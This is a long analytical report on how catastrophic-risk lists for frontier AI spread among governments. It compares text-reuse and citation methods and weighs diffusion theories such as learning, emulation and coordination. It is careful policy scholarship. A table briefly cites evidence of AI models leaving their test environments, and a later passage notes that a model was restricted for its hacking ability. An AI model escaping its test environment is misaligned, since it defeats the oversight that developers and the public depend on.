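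Unlike the American laws, that report treats crime and other misuse, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing dangers, because they already cause harm. It calls the conditions that could trigger catastrophic risks "insufficiently understood". It also assesses how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier AI. Most have institutions to do so, but fewer than 30% have stable arrangements for reporting incidents or for limiting what a deployed system may do. Even if a government copied the whole list into law, it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold for cyber capabilities without people to test for them.

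Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria accepted an early version of the list when they signed the Bletchley Declaration. But they were not members of the G7, which wrote the version that Europe copied. The citations in the Concordia and Z.AI framework are a small example of the result. Tse and colleagues cite a declaration by the G77, the main group of developing countries, and a UN General Assembly resolution to support the claim that open models benefit poorer regions. They rely on international expert reports, companies and researchers when discussing the dangers.

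## Can the spread be measured by counting shared text and citations?

Counting shared text and citations can measure only part of the spread, and either count alone would miss much of it. Counting shared words works well for the American state laws, where legislators copied long passages, but badly for the EU Code, whose drafters rewrote most of what they took. Counting citations works better for the Code, which cites recital 110 as one of its grounds, than for the state laws, because statutes seldom cite their sources.

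### Overlapping runs of words

The simplest method is to strip out punctuation and capital letters, then cut each text into overlapping runs of words. In runs of three, "release of a chemical" becomes "release of a" and "of a chemical". The Jaccard score is the share of all the different runs that appear in both texts:

Jaccard(A, B) = runs in both A and B ÷ runs in A, B or both

The score goes from 0 (nothing shared) to 1 (the same runs). It works best for texts of similar length. Suppose a legislator copies a clause with 12 runs into a law with 5,000. The Jaccard score for the clause and the law is 12 ÷ 5,000, or 0.0024, which looks like no copying at all. Containment solves this problem by dividing by the length of the clause alone:

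Containment(A in B) = runs in both A and B ÷ runs in A

Here it is 12 ÷ 12, or 1.

Two pairs of clauses illustrate how the scores work. California's definition of catastrophic risk, as given in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), includes "assistance in the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear weapon", and New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same words. The second pair is about cyberattacks. Recital 110 includes the phrase "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use can be enabled", and the EU Code lists "automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use, and attack scaling".

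| Length of run | California and New York: shared runs | Jaccard | Recital 110 and EU Code: shared runs | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 13 of 13 | 1 | 4 of 15 | 0.27 |
| Two words | 13 of 13 | 1 | 2 of 15 | 0.13 |
| Three words | 12 of 12 | 1 | 0 of 15 | 0 |

The recital and the Code share four single words and two word pairs, "vulnerability discovery" and "operational use". They share no sequence of three words, so a researcher matching texts by three-word sequences would find no connection, even though the Code cites the recital in the first sentence of its list.

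Trivial edits also lower the score. California's definition refers to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people". If another legislature copied this but wrote "fifty", seven of the nine three-word runs would still match, but the Jaccard score would drop to 7 ÷ 11, or 0.64. Researchers can avoid this by converting all numbers to the same form before comparing the texts.

### Local alignment

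Local alignment, which biologists developed to compare genetic sequences, can match passages even when some of the words differ. A program adds points for matching words and subtracts points for mismatches and for gaps, where one text has extra words. It then looks for the pair of passages, one from each text, with the highest total.

The program does this by filling in a grid, with one text's words down the side and the other's along the top. The score in row i and column j is the largest of four numbers:

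M(i, j) = max { M(i−1, j−1) + s, M(i−1, j) + g, M(i, j−1) + g, 0 }

Here s is the score for pairing the two words and g is the penalty for a gap. The zero lets the program abandon a bad match and start again, so unrelated text around a copied clause doesn't lower its score. The program finds the highest score in the grid and traces back from there to find where the match began.

*Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) gave 3 points for each matching word and subtracted 2 for each mismatch and 3 for starting a gap. With these weights, the recital and the Code gain 6 points for "vulnerability discovery", lose 4 for the next two words and gain 6 for "operational use", for a total of 8. A perfect match for the recital's nine words would score 27. Alignment therefore finds a link that a search for shared three-word runs misses, though a score of 8 could easily occur by chance.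 The 14 words shared by California and New York score 42.

Linder and colleagues used the method on about 500,000 state bills from 2008 to 2015. They compared each bill with the 500 most similar ones and got about 225 million alignments. They checked the results against tables in which the National Conference of State Legislatures groups bills on the same subject. Pairs of bills that scored above 100 were usually in the same table, so a high score is good evidence of similar policy. But most pairs from the same table scored lower, so a low score is weak evidence against it. Overall, alignment did only slightly better than a simple comparison of vocabulary, scoring 0.17 against 0.15 on a measure where random guessing scored 0.06.

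Even an exact copy of one item on a risk list could score below 100, because a score of 100 requires at least 34 matching words. Two matches that are excellent evidence of copying would also fall short. The run of 27 words shared by the White House commitments and the G7 code would score 81 on its own, and the 31 words shared by the G7 code and recital 110 would score 93.

Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014), in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, had earlier used local alignment to find the origins of Obamacare, the 2010 US health care law. They split every version of every bill from the Congress that passed it into 119,704 sections. Comparing all pairs letter by letter would have taken too long, so they aligned only pairs that shared at least five runs of ten words. Of the law's 432 substantive sections, 312 matched sections of 204 earlier bills. Some of those bills came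 from Republicans, all of whom opposed the law.

People then checked a sample of the matches. The program had caught 97% of the policy ideas that two bills really shared, but only 65% of the matches it flagged were correct. Most of the mistakes were boilerplate, such as standard clauses requiring a report. Wilkerson and colleagues trained another program to remove such clauses. Linder and colleagues instead reduced the score of any match that resembled many others:

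adjusted score = score × (1 − average similarity to 1,000 random matches)

Both solutions matter for the shared list because it contains the well-known boilerplate phrase "chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear". But neither can show why two texts match. Wilkerson and colleagues state that text reuse methods "cannot establish causality", and they relied on dates and each bill's history to argue that one bill had influenced another.

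### Paraphrase and citations

Sentence embeddings can detect borrowing that a drafter has reworded. A language model turns each sentence into a long list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers usually compare two lists, A and B, with cosine similarity:

cosine(A, B) = (A · B) ÷ (|A| × |B|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom corrects for the size of the lists. Two lists whose numbers are in the same proportions score 1, while a score near 0 means the sentences have little in common.

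Kim, Griggs and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills*, tested how well language models recognize reworded law. People sorted 4,721 pairs of passages from US bills into five grades, from identical to unrelated. The best model trained on these labels scored 76.9 out of 100 for assigning the right grade, compared with 37.7 for local alignment. The models did worst on pairs that were only partly related, and the recital and the Code are probably such a pair. Kim and colleagues also left out passages of 30 words or fewer because their similarity is hard to measure.

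A more basic weakness of embeddings is that they give high scores to sentences with similar meanings, even when neither writer borrowed from the other. If the lists had a common cause, two officials who had never read each other's work could both write a sentence about AI models finding software flaws, and the sentences would score high. A high score is therefore much weaker evidence of borrowing than a long run of identical words.

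A citation network represents each document as a point, with an arrow to every document it cites, and ignores the wording. Points with many incoming arrows are the sources that other writers rely on, or at least want to be seen relying on. For the frontier AI texts, an arrow would run from the EU Code to recital 110. None would run from the recital to the G7 code, because the recital credits only unnamed "international approaches". The network would therefore miss this link, one of the best-documented cases of copying in the series.

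### Three studies of AI policy

In *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University searched for copies of model bills, which are templates that outside groups write for legislators. They compared 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions, introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, with three templates: one reportedly developed by the human resources company Workday, one from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, and one from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC). A program compared sentences of at least ten words by counting the insertions and deletions needed to turn one into the other. A bill counted as highly similar to a template if at least ten of the template's sentences had a match of 80% or more in the bill.

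Twelve bills passed this test for the Lawyers' Committee template, nine for Workday's and four for ALEC's, which is at most 25 bills, or about 1.4% of the total. The method did find a known case, the federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024. Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026) note in *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools* that this bill was explicitly based on the Lawyers' Committee template. The comparison also showed that the bill omitted the template's section on data security.

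The choice of cutoff affected the results. Journalists at The Record had already linked six state bills to Workday's template. One of them, from Connecticut, fell below the cutoff, and the program found an Oklahoma bill that was not on their list. The cutoff would be a serious problem for tracking the shared list, because California's definition of catastrophic risk has fewer than ten sentences. A bill that copied the whole definition and nothing else would not count as highly similar to SB 53.

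*Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a paper presented at a conference in April 2026, covers more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025. Copying between states was rare and mostly confined to definitions, while repetition within a state was common. Bills from different states rarely share wording just because they are all about AI, so the near-identical definitions in California, New York and Illinois are unusual. Because repetition within a state is common, anyone counting bills could mistake several versions of one sponsor's bill for separate adoptions.

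The most detailed study of citations, *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), covers AI guidance from education departments in 35 states and Puerto Rico. It traced 5,351 references to 328 sources, including laws, companies and non-profits. Only 61 links ran from one state to another. In 53 of these, a state only listed another's work as a reference or resource. In the other eight, the state said it had taken material from the other. Wisconsin, for example, described material as "borrowed from" Washington.

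Oregon, North Carolina and Washington were among the most cited states, and all three had published early. But publishing early didn't guarantee citations, since California was the second state to publish and only four states cited it. The paper discloses that one of its lead authors co-wrote Washington's guidance.

Memon and colleagues also used the Jaccard score to compare the states' lists of sources. The average score for a pair of states was 0.13, so a typical pair shared about one in eight of the sources that either cited. States in the same region had lists no more alike than those of distant states. The shared sources were mostly federal law and a few connected non-profits. One of these non-profits, TeachAI, appeared in 28 of the 36 documents.

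The researchers then compared the wording with TeachAI's guidance. Wyoming used the non-profit's template word for word, and West Virginia and Utah adapted it. Across the documents, the researchers found 6,239 shared runs of ten words and 88 pairs of sentences with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98. The runs overlap, so one copied passage of 100 words would account for 91 of them. Utah cited no other state, but its text closely resembled West Virginia's in places because both states had adapted the same template. Someone who saw only those two documents might have concluded that one state had copied the other.

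None of these three studies traces the catastrophic risk lists. The ACLU and Brown sample ended before California's July 2025 draft, and the team looked for copies of three templates, not of SB 1047. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, by Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), covers safety policies, but it uses a set of criteria to score how much each policy emphasizes aims such as safety, national security or civil rights. Two laws could get the same score without sharing a source. CSIS and METR compared the contents of frontier AI rules and company frameworks in detail but did not score the shared wording.

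### What can mislead

Researchers could avoid the problem of wording by comparing only the categories. California's law covers three of the four categories on the shared list and the EU Code covers all four, which gives a Jaccard score of 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75. But with only four categories, almost any two lists of catastrophic risks will score high, so a high score is little evidence that one list came from the other.

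Four of the 12 runs in the California weapons clause come entirely from the stock phrase "chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear weapon". Any two laws that mention these weapons could share those four runs. Removing them changes nothing here, because the other eight also match. In a text that mentions the weapons only in passing, they might be the only runs that match.

Two texts can share wording even if neither was copied directly from the other. Recital 110 shares wording with both the G7 code and the White House commitments, so a program that linked every matching pair would make it look as if EU legislators had used both. The recital's copied mistakes, however, point to the G7 text. One of them is a missing comma in "design acquisition", which researchers would lose if they removed punctuation before comparing the texts.

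Illinois's definition is harder to trace because the California and New York definitions are almost identical. Comparing the final texts could not show which one Illinois legislators copied.

Counting shared text can't show whether a Chinese standard borrowed from a law written in English, because the two have no runs of words in common. Comparing English translations helps, but translators tend to choose familiar terms. A translator who knows the Western literature may write "loss of control" for a Chinese phrase with a somewhat different meaning, which would create a match that wasn't in the original. Pham and colleagues left out bills from Puerto Rico's legislature because most were in Spanish and their tools could not process them.

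Counting formal citations favours expert reports, which have footnotes, over laws and declarations, whose drafters often don't say what they read. This could make experts look more influential than they were.

### A design for the risk lists

A study of the catastrophic risk lists should first test its method on known cases of borrowing, such as New York's use of SB 53 and the Code's stated reliance on recital 110. It should also include pairs of texts whose drafters had no known contact, to see how often the method reports copying by mistake. If the method can't detect the Code's reliance on recital 110, a low score for a Korean or Chinese text is weak evidence against borrowing.

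Researchers measuring the spread this way would need dated drafts as well as final texts. They should compare the lists item by item, because a whole law contains so much other material that a copied risk category would hardly affect the similarity score. They should also keep an unedited copy of each text, including its punctuation and mistakes.

To deal with stock phrases, the researchers could give rare runs more weight. They would first assemble a background collection of weapons treaties, export controls, cybersecurity standards and ordinary legislation. If the collection has N documents and a run appears in d of them, its weight could be:

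weight = ln(N ÷ d)

In a collection of 1,000 documents, a run of words found in only one document has a weight of 6.9, ten times the 0.69 given to a run found in 500. A common run such as "chemical, biological, radiological" would therefore add much less to the score than a rare one such as "an entire domain activity".

Two texts may share wording because both drew on a third, so all three need to be compared. To test whether EU legislators used the White House list directly, a researcher would take the wording that recital 110 shares with it and remove everything that also appears in the G7 code. If nothing distinctive is left, there is no textual evidence of a direct link. If something is left, the legislators may have used the White House list or an unpublished draft. Where two possible sources are identical, as for Illinois, only drafting records or interviews could show which was used.

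When texts are in different languages, people who read both should compare the originals. They should also check for domestic precedents, such as China's grouping of missiles with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Researchers should also look for citations in committee analyses, press releases and consultation papers. They should record unnamed sources, such as "international approaches", separately, and distinguish a reference from an admission of borrowing, as Memon and colleagues did. They could then ask the drafters which documents they consulted.

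The researchers should report the scores for wording, meaning and citations separately, because combining them would hide the most useful differences. A citation with little shared wording suggests that the drafters knew the earlier text and reworked it, as in the EU Code. If two lists are similar only in meaning, their drafters may have borrowed ideas without copying wording or citing a source, or they may have reached the same view separately. Counting matches in the finished texts can't show which happened.

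## Did governments learn, imitate, coordinate or reach the same answer separately?

Each explanation fits part of the record. The G7 governments negotiated a common text in 2023. New York and Illinois adopted almost all of California's definition, probably so that their laws would match. The US government changed its policy in 2026 because of what a new model could do, but by then the list was almost three years old. Apart from the White House, which published first, there is no clear case of a government writing the list without having seen another version.

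### How to tell the mechanisms apart

The political scientists Shipan and Volden tested these explanations in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008) by tracking three kinds of anti-smoking law in the 675 largest American cities from 1975 to 2000. They distinguished learning, in which officials pay attention to the policy, from imitation (their word for emulation), in which officials pay attention to the government that adopted it. Someone who avoids a hot burner after seeing another person touch it is learning, while someone who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did is imitating.

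Researchers can't observe these motives directly, so Shipan and Volden used indirect measures. If a city became more likely to pass a smoking ban as bans spread across its state, they counted that as learning, because officials had more results to study. If it followed its nearest larger neighbour, they counted that as imitation. They found both, along with competition, in which a city worries about losing business to its neighbours, and coercion, in which a stronger government dictates the choice. For example, state legislatures barred cities from passing stricter bans, which was a deliberate tobacco industry strategy. Imitation faded sooner than the other effects, and larger cities imitated less.

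The proxy for learning worked because smoking bans were effective and cities rarely repealed them. Shipan and Volden accept that without such clear success, it would be harder to tell what cities had learned. Lists of AI catastrophes have no such record. If no catastrophe happens, the list may have helped, or the danger may always have been small.

In *The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) used the same four mechanisms to explain the spread of free markets and democracy between countries. Their null hypothesis, which stands unless the evidence rules it out, is that each government decided independently. They point out that a government can learn something false. They expect emulation when officials can't tell which policy is better and so follow experts, fashionable theories or countries they regard as peers.

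Holzinger and Knill (2005), in *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence*, compare independent decisions to people opening umbrellas at the same time in a rainstorm. They count decisions as independent only if the governments don't know what the others have chosen. They also describe "transnational problem-solving", in which experts from several countries work out together what the problem is and how to solve it, and each government then adopts the result. This process is partly learning and partly coordination.

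A theory about organisations fits the companies better. *The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell 2000, first published in 1983) argues that organisations grow more alike through coercion, copying and professional norms. AI developers face all three. California and the EU require them to assess catastrophic risks. Newcomers after the Seoul summit had three published safety frameworks to copy, and a company unsure how to define a dangerous model can look responsible by using the same headings as Anthropic. A small group of specialists also advises companies on how to write these frameworks.

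Even a clear pattern of governments adopting a policy one after another may not be diffusion. *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (Volden, Ting and Carpenter, 2008) compares two versions of a model in which governments don't know at first how well a policy works. In one, they learn only by trying it themselves, and in the other they also see one another's results. The two versions produce such similar patterns that much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have come from governments that learned only from their own experience.

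Adam (2016), in *Simulating policy diffusion through learning*, looked for a better test by simulating 49 states on a computer. The simulation is based on a rule under which a government changes policy when

E(new) × U(new) − E(old) × U(old) > C ÷ p

Here E is how well a policy works, U is its political benefit, C is the cost of reform and p is the chance that the reform succeeds. Learning changes only E. Clusters of states with the same policy could appear whether states learned from their own experience or from their neighbours', so clusters alone are weak evidence that states learned from one another. Repeated reversals without a change in political leadership were better evidence.

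The AI laws are too new for this test, because California passed the first of the three state laws in September 2025. President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110, but that followed a change of government.

The mechanisms nevertheless lead to different predictions about the list:

| Mechanism | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Learning | Entries come and go as the evidence about each danger changes |
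| Emulation | Governments adopt the whole package, including entries they have not examined |
| Coordination | Records of agreement, and clauses written to match |
| Competition | Governments lighten their rules when rivals for AI investment do |
| Coercion | A powerful government pushes for the list, and those that depend on it give way |
| Common cause | Governments with no contact write similar lists |

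Gilardi (2010) warns that the evidence in diffusion research is usually too ambiguous to separate learning, competition and emulation convincingly. Some, but not all, of the AI record is similarly ambiguous.

### Did the list follow the evidence?

| Danger | On official lists since | Evidence specific to AI | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | July 2023 | Company tests, virology questions, a laboratory trial | None visible |
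| Chemical weapons | July 2023 | Company tests, a drug-design system that proposed toxic molecules | None visible |
| Radiological weapons | July 2023 | None in the California report | Still in the state laws |
| Nuclear weapons | Oct 2023 | One example, about uranium, in the California report | Still in the state laws |
| Cyberattack | July 2023 | Company tests, real attacks, Mythos | New federal order, but no change in the state definition |
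| Loss of control | Oct 2023 | Experiments, models that left their test environments | Clause on unintended hacking in the White House accord |
| Manipulation | July 2025, in the EU Code | Persuasion tests in Shanghai | Still absent from the state laws |

The best test of whether AI helps novices with biology came out in February 2026, after most of the lists. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, which is better evidence of what novices can do than a written test. Help from AI models of mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of tasks. Illinois legislators passed their law that May without dropping or narrowing the entry on biological weapons.

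That doesn't show that they ignored evidence, because a belief can change a lot without changing a list. Suppose a legislator thought there was a 50% chance that models substantially help novices. Suppose also that a trial would find no clear effect 20% of the time if models did help, and 95% of the time if they didn't. After such a trial, the chance that models help would be

(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.17

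The legislator's estimate would fall from 50% to 17%. But a 17% chance of contributing to a pandemic is more than enough reason to make companies test for it. The trial also provides little evidence about newer models or skilled users.

Additions to the list are a better test than removals of whether it was based on evidence. If it was, dangers with more evidence should have been added first, but this did not always happen. California made loss of control a category in 2025, when its expert report had only indirect evidence for it. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests gave more cause for concern about persuasion than about cyberattacks, but American state laws cover cyberattacks and not manipulation.

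The federal response to Anthropic's Mythos model is the clearest case of learning. The Trump administration had opposed AI regulation for more than a year. After Anthropic restricted the model's release in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, the White House briefly considered reviewing the most capable models before release, which CSIS says was a first for this administration. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was "studying possibly an executive order" to make sure such models were safe before release. CAISI, the federal testing body, already had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

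The order President Trump signed in June was weaker than Hassett had suggested. It asked agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access before release, and according to GCSP it focuses on cybersecurity. On 12 June the government also used export controls to bar non-US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. The same administration had changed course on the danger for which there was new evidence. Officials may have wanted to keep a powerful tool from rivals as well as to improve safety.

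This was learning from a model rather than from another government, so it was not diffusion. It also did not change the state definition. After Mythos, Illinois still adopted California's narrow cyber entry, which leaves out help for human attackers. A tool that finds thousands of software flaws is useful to human attackers too, so legislators revising the list in light of the evidence would have had good reason to add such help. Illinois legislators were willing to depart from California on other points, since they added audits.

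Governments may also respond more readily to evidence of danger than to evidence of safety. Simmons and colleagues describe a similar bias in Lee and Strang's study of public-sector job cuts, where governments acted on signs that cuts had helped the economy but gave little weight to signs that larger public sectors were good for growth. In AI, Mythos led to a new federal policy within about two months, while the laboratory trial had no visible effect on the laws. Two cases can't establish a bias, and it is sensible to give some extra weight to evidence of danger, since missing a catastrophe does far more harm than running an unnecessary test.

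### Why radiological and nuclear weapons stay on the list

One reason is that weapons officials treat CBRN as a single category. A drafter who leaves out "radiological" may have to explain why the state is less worried about dirty bombs. Keeping the word also places little burden on companies whose models give no useful help with such weapons.

The scale of the harm is a good argument for keeping nuclear weapons on the list. Even a very small chance that an AI model could help someone build one might justify testing for it. The argument is much weaker for radiological weapons, which METR expects to cause relatively few deaths.

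Secrecy could explain some of the missing evidence. Governments have good reason not to publish what a model gets right about bomb design, and the American taskforce set up in November 2024 was supposed to test for nuclear and radiological risks. Officials may therefore know more than the public reports show. But legislators in California and New York probably did not base their wording on classified tests.

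The people who have to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers have more often narrowed the category. OpenAI's framework, METR's sample policy and the joint British and American tests all leave out nuclear and radiological weapons, although half the companies in METR's comparison keep all four types. Still, the narrowing is what we would expect if drafters inherited the grouping and testers then had to decide which parts of it they could measure.

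The public debate about AI and nuclear weapons is also partly about risks other than AI helping someone build a weapon. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* lists "nuclear stability" among the areas that AI is entering, and GCSP mentions the use of AI to probe nuclear command systems. California's weapons clause covers helping to create or release a weapon. A model that gave a president a false warning of a missile attack would pose a nuclear danger without obviously falling under that clause. Legislators who keep the word "nuclear" on the list therefore haven't necessarily covered the nuclear risks that specialists discuss.

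### Packages, pressure and the Brussels effect

If governments imitated one another, we would expect them to adopt the whole list. The American states largely did so, but countries mostly did not. The EU added manipulation, China's standards committee listed missiles where others listed radiological weapons, and Korea's law has no list of catastrophes.

Emulation may better explain why so many countries signed the early declarations. Simmons and colleagues cite a study by Strang and Chang, which found that many countries ratified international labour treaties guaranteeing welfare rights, but only developed ones then spent more on welfare. Similarly, signing the Bletchley Declaration didn't give poorer countries the staff or laboratories to test AI models.

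A study of earlier state policies suggests that California's reputation alone won't be enough to get its definition into federal law. In *Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law*, Connor and Clauset (2018) examined 170 policies that began in the states, 81 of which became national. They tried to predict which ones would, using facts such as the policy's subject and the early adopters' wealth, ideology and reputation for innovation. Their model was right about 57% of the time, compared with 52% for always guessing "no". The number of states that had adopted a policy was a better guide to when it would become national. The study doesn't cover copying between states.

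Competition explains why companies' duties were weakened better than it explains what is on the list. Simmons and colleagues expect competition to matter when a policy affects trade or investment fairly quickly. Heavy fines or a ban on releasing a model might do that, but having to consider radiological weapons in a risk assessment is unlikely to make a company leave New York.

The most obvious attempts at coercion were against AI rules. The US government opposed the EU Code, and in December 2025 President Trump threatened to withhold money from states with conflicting AI laws. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, that pressure led Colorado, Utah and Texas to roll back or narrow AI legislation, but it did not stop New York or Illinois. A gentler form of power may have helped the list spread in 2023. Simmons and colleagues note that a powerful country's policy can become the obvious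 one for others to adopt. With an American list already before them, G7 officials would have found it easier to amend that list than to replace it.

The EU can also exert pressure through the size of its market. The law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way European rules spread abroad. Companies that need European customers may follow EU rules everywhere, and other governments may then adopt similar ones. The GW Regulatory Studies Center gives the example of companies that apply Europe's data protection law worldwide instead of running separate systems.

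Nvidia's framework and METR's sample policy echo the EU Code, which suggests a Brussels effect. But the Brussels effect can't explain where the list came from, because most of recital 110 goes back to the White House commitments. It doesn't explain the American state laws either, since legislators copying Europe would probably have included manipulation. CSIS adds that California's SB 1047 went further than European legislators were willing to go, by requiring shutdown powers and imposing duties on the operators of computing clusters.

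### Evolved together or arrived separately?

CSIS proposes "coevolution" instead of the Brussels effect, arguing that the same people and organisations shaped all the frameworks between autumn 2023 and 2025. The AI industry is so concentrated that the same few companies lobbied everywhere. Some civil society groups that worked on both the EU Code and the state bills shared philanthropic funders. Yoshua Bengio campaigned for SB 1047 and then helped lead work on the EU Code. This is what Holzinger and Knill call transnational problem-solving.

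Coevolution is a good explanation because it can account for differences as well as similarities. People can bring the same ideas to Sacramento and Brussels and get different laws, because the legislators and legal traditions differ. CSIS also notes that voices from the Global South are "conspicuously absent" from the process. Brazil and India have adopted less of the list than the EU or California, as we would expect if the list spread mainly through people who knew one another.

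But coevolution explains the list of risks less well than it explains the procedures, on which CSIS found the most agreement. CSIS's account begins in autumn 2023, after the White House commitments had covered much of the list. CSIS calls Executive Order 14110 the first internationally influential document on governing frontier AI, but the wording that reached the G7 and the EU came from those earlier commitments. The shared network probably helped keep the list in circulation, but is less likely to have produced it.

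An article republished by GCSP gives the rival account, that common safeguards and a shared list of dangers are "emerging independently across Washington, Beijing, Brussels, Seoul, and Abu Dhabi". The article is about *The Essential Convergence* (2026), a report by the Strategic Foresight Group, a Mumbai think tank. ICT4Peace, a foundation that co-hosted the report's launch, claims only that four categories of extreme risk have begun to appear in policies and scientific warnings worldwide, which could be true whether or not governments copied one another.

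The best argument that governments reached the same answer separately is that China and the United States are rivals with little wish to look alike. China's science ministry called for human control of AI in 2021, before any of the Western lists, and the country's standards committee groups weapons in its own way. The two governments also face some of the same threats, such as terrorists with a new pathogen, and don't need to imitate each other to worry about them. According to GCSP, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists.

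Strictly, governments act independently only if they don't know about one another's choices, but China, Korea, India and Brazil all signed the Bletchley Declaration. According to GCSP's launch page for *The Essential Convergence* (2026), the report draws on "expert consultations across several regions", but those experts may well have read the same papers or worked on the same texts.

The similar thresholds for computing power are also hard to explain if governments chose them independently. Korea, China and American legislators use figures near 10²⁶ operations, which GCSP treats as a sign of agreement. Governments could each have thought of biological weapons on their own, but nothing about the technology makes 10²⁶ the natural threshold, and the EU chose 10²⁵. CSIS traces the American figure to Executive Order 14110. The match could be chance, since there are only a few round numbers to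 choose from, but borrowing is more likely.

A common cause could still explain the timing. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 showed every government that AI was advancing quickly, which gave them all a reason to act in 2023. But it doesn't explain why they wrote about self-replication or radiological weapons.

### Which mechanism fits which channel

| Channel | Best fit | What else could explain it |
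|---|---|---|
| White House list to G7 code | Coordination | American influence over the draft |
| G7 code to recital 110 | Coordination | Emulation |
| California to New York and Illinois | Coordination | Emulation, company lobbying |
| Expert reports and shared authors | Joint problem-solving | Learning, emulation |
| Company frameworks after Seoul | Copying under uncertainty | Common cause, since the models are similar |
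| Safety institutes' test methods | Coordination | Learning from one another's tests |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework | Learning from foreign work | Emulation |
| China's early concern with human control | Common cause | Earlier contact between scientists |
| US response to Mythos | Learning | Rivalry with China |

Learning and emulation are hardest to separate where experts are involved. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary, notes that the report offers evidence but no specific policy recommendations. A legislator who changes their mind after reading the report has learned, while one who cites it because respected people wrote it is closer to emulating, but the citation looks the same in either case. Simmons and colleagues accept that the two are hard to tell apart when officials take their cues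 from a small circle. In California, Senator Wiener dropped the word "unclear" when he quoted the expert report, which hints that the evidence served partly to support a decision already made.

Emulation and coordination are just as hard to separate in the state laws, because both lead to matching text. Governor Hochul's reason for following California combines them. She wanted a "unified benchmark" among the "leading tech states". A shared benchmark is coordination, but the phrase "leading tech states" suggests emulation too, because it implies that she cared which states New York was grouped with.

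The provisions on future federal rules can help distinguish imitation from coordination. A state that mainly wants companies to face one set of rules should accept a federal substitute if it is strict enough, while a state that mainly wants to resemble California has little reason to. All three states accept federal substitutes to some extent, though New York may simply have copied California's provision with the rest. Illinois accepts them for more of its rules than California does, so Illinois, at least, seems to have wanted a single set of rules.
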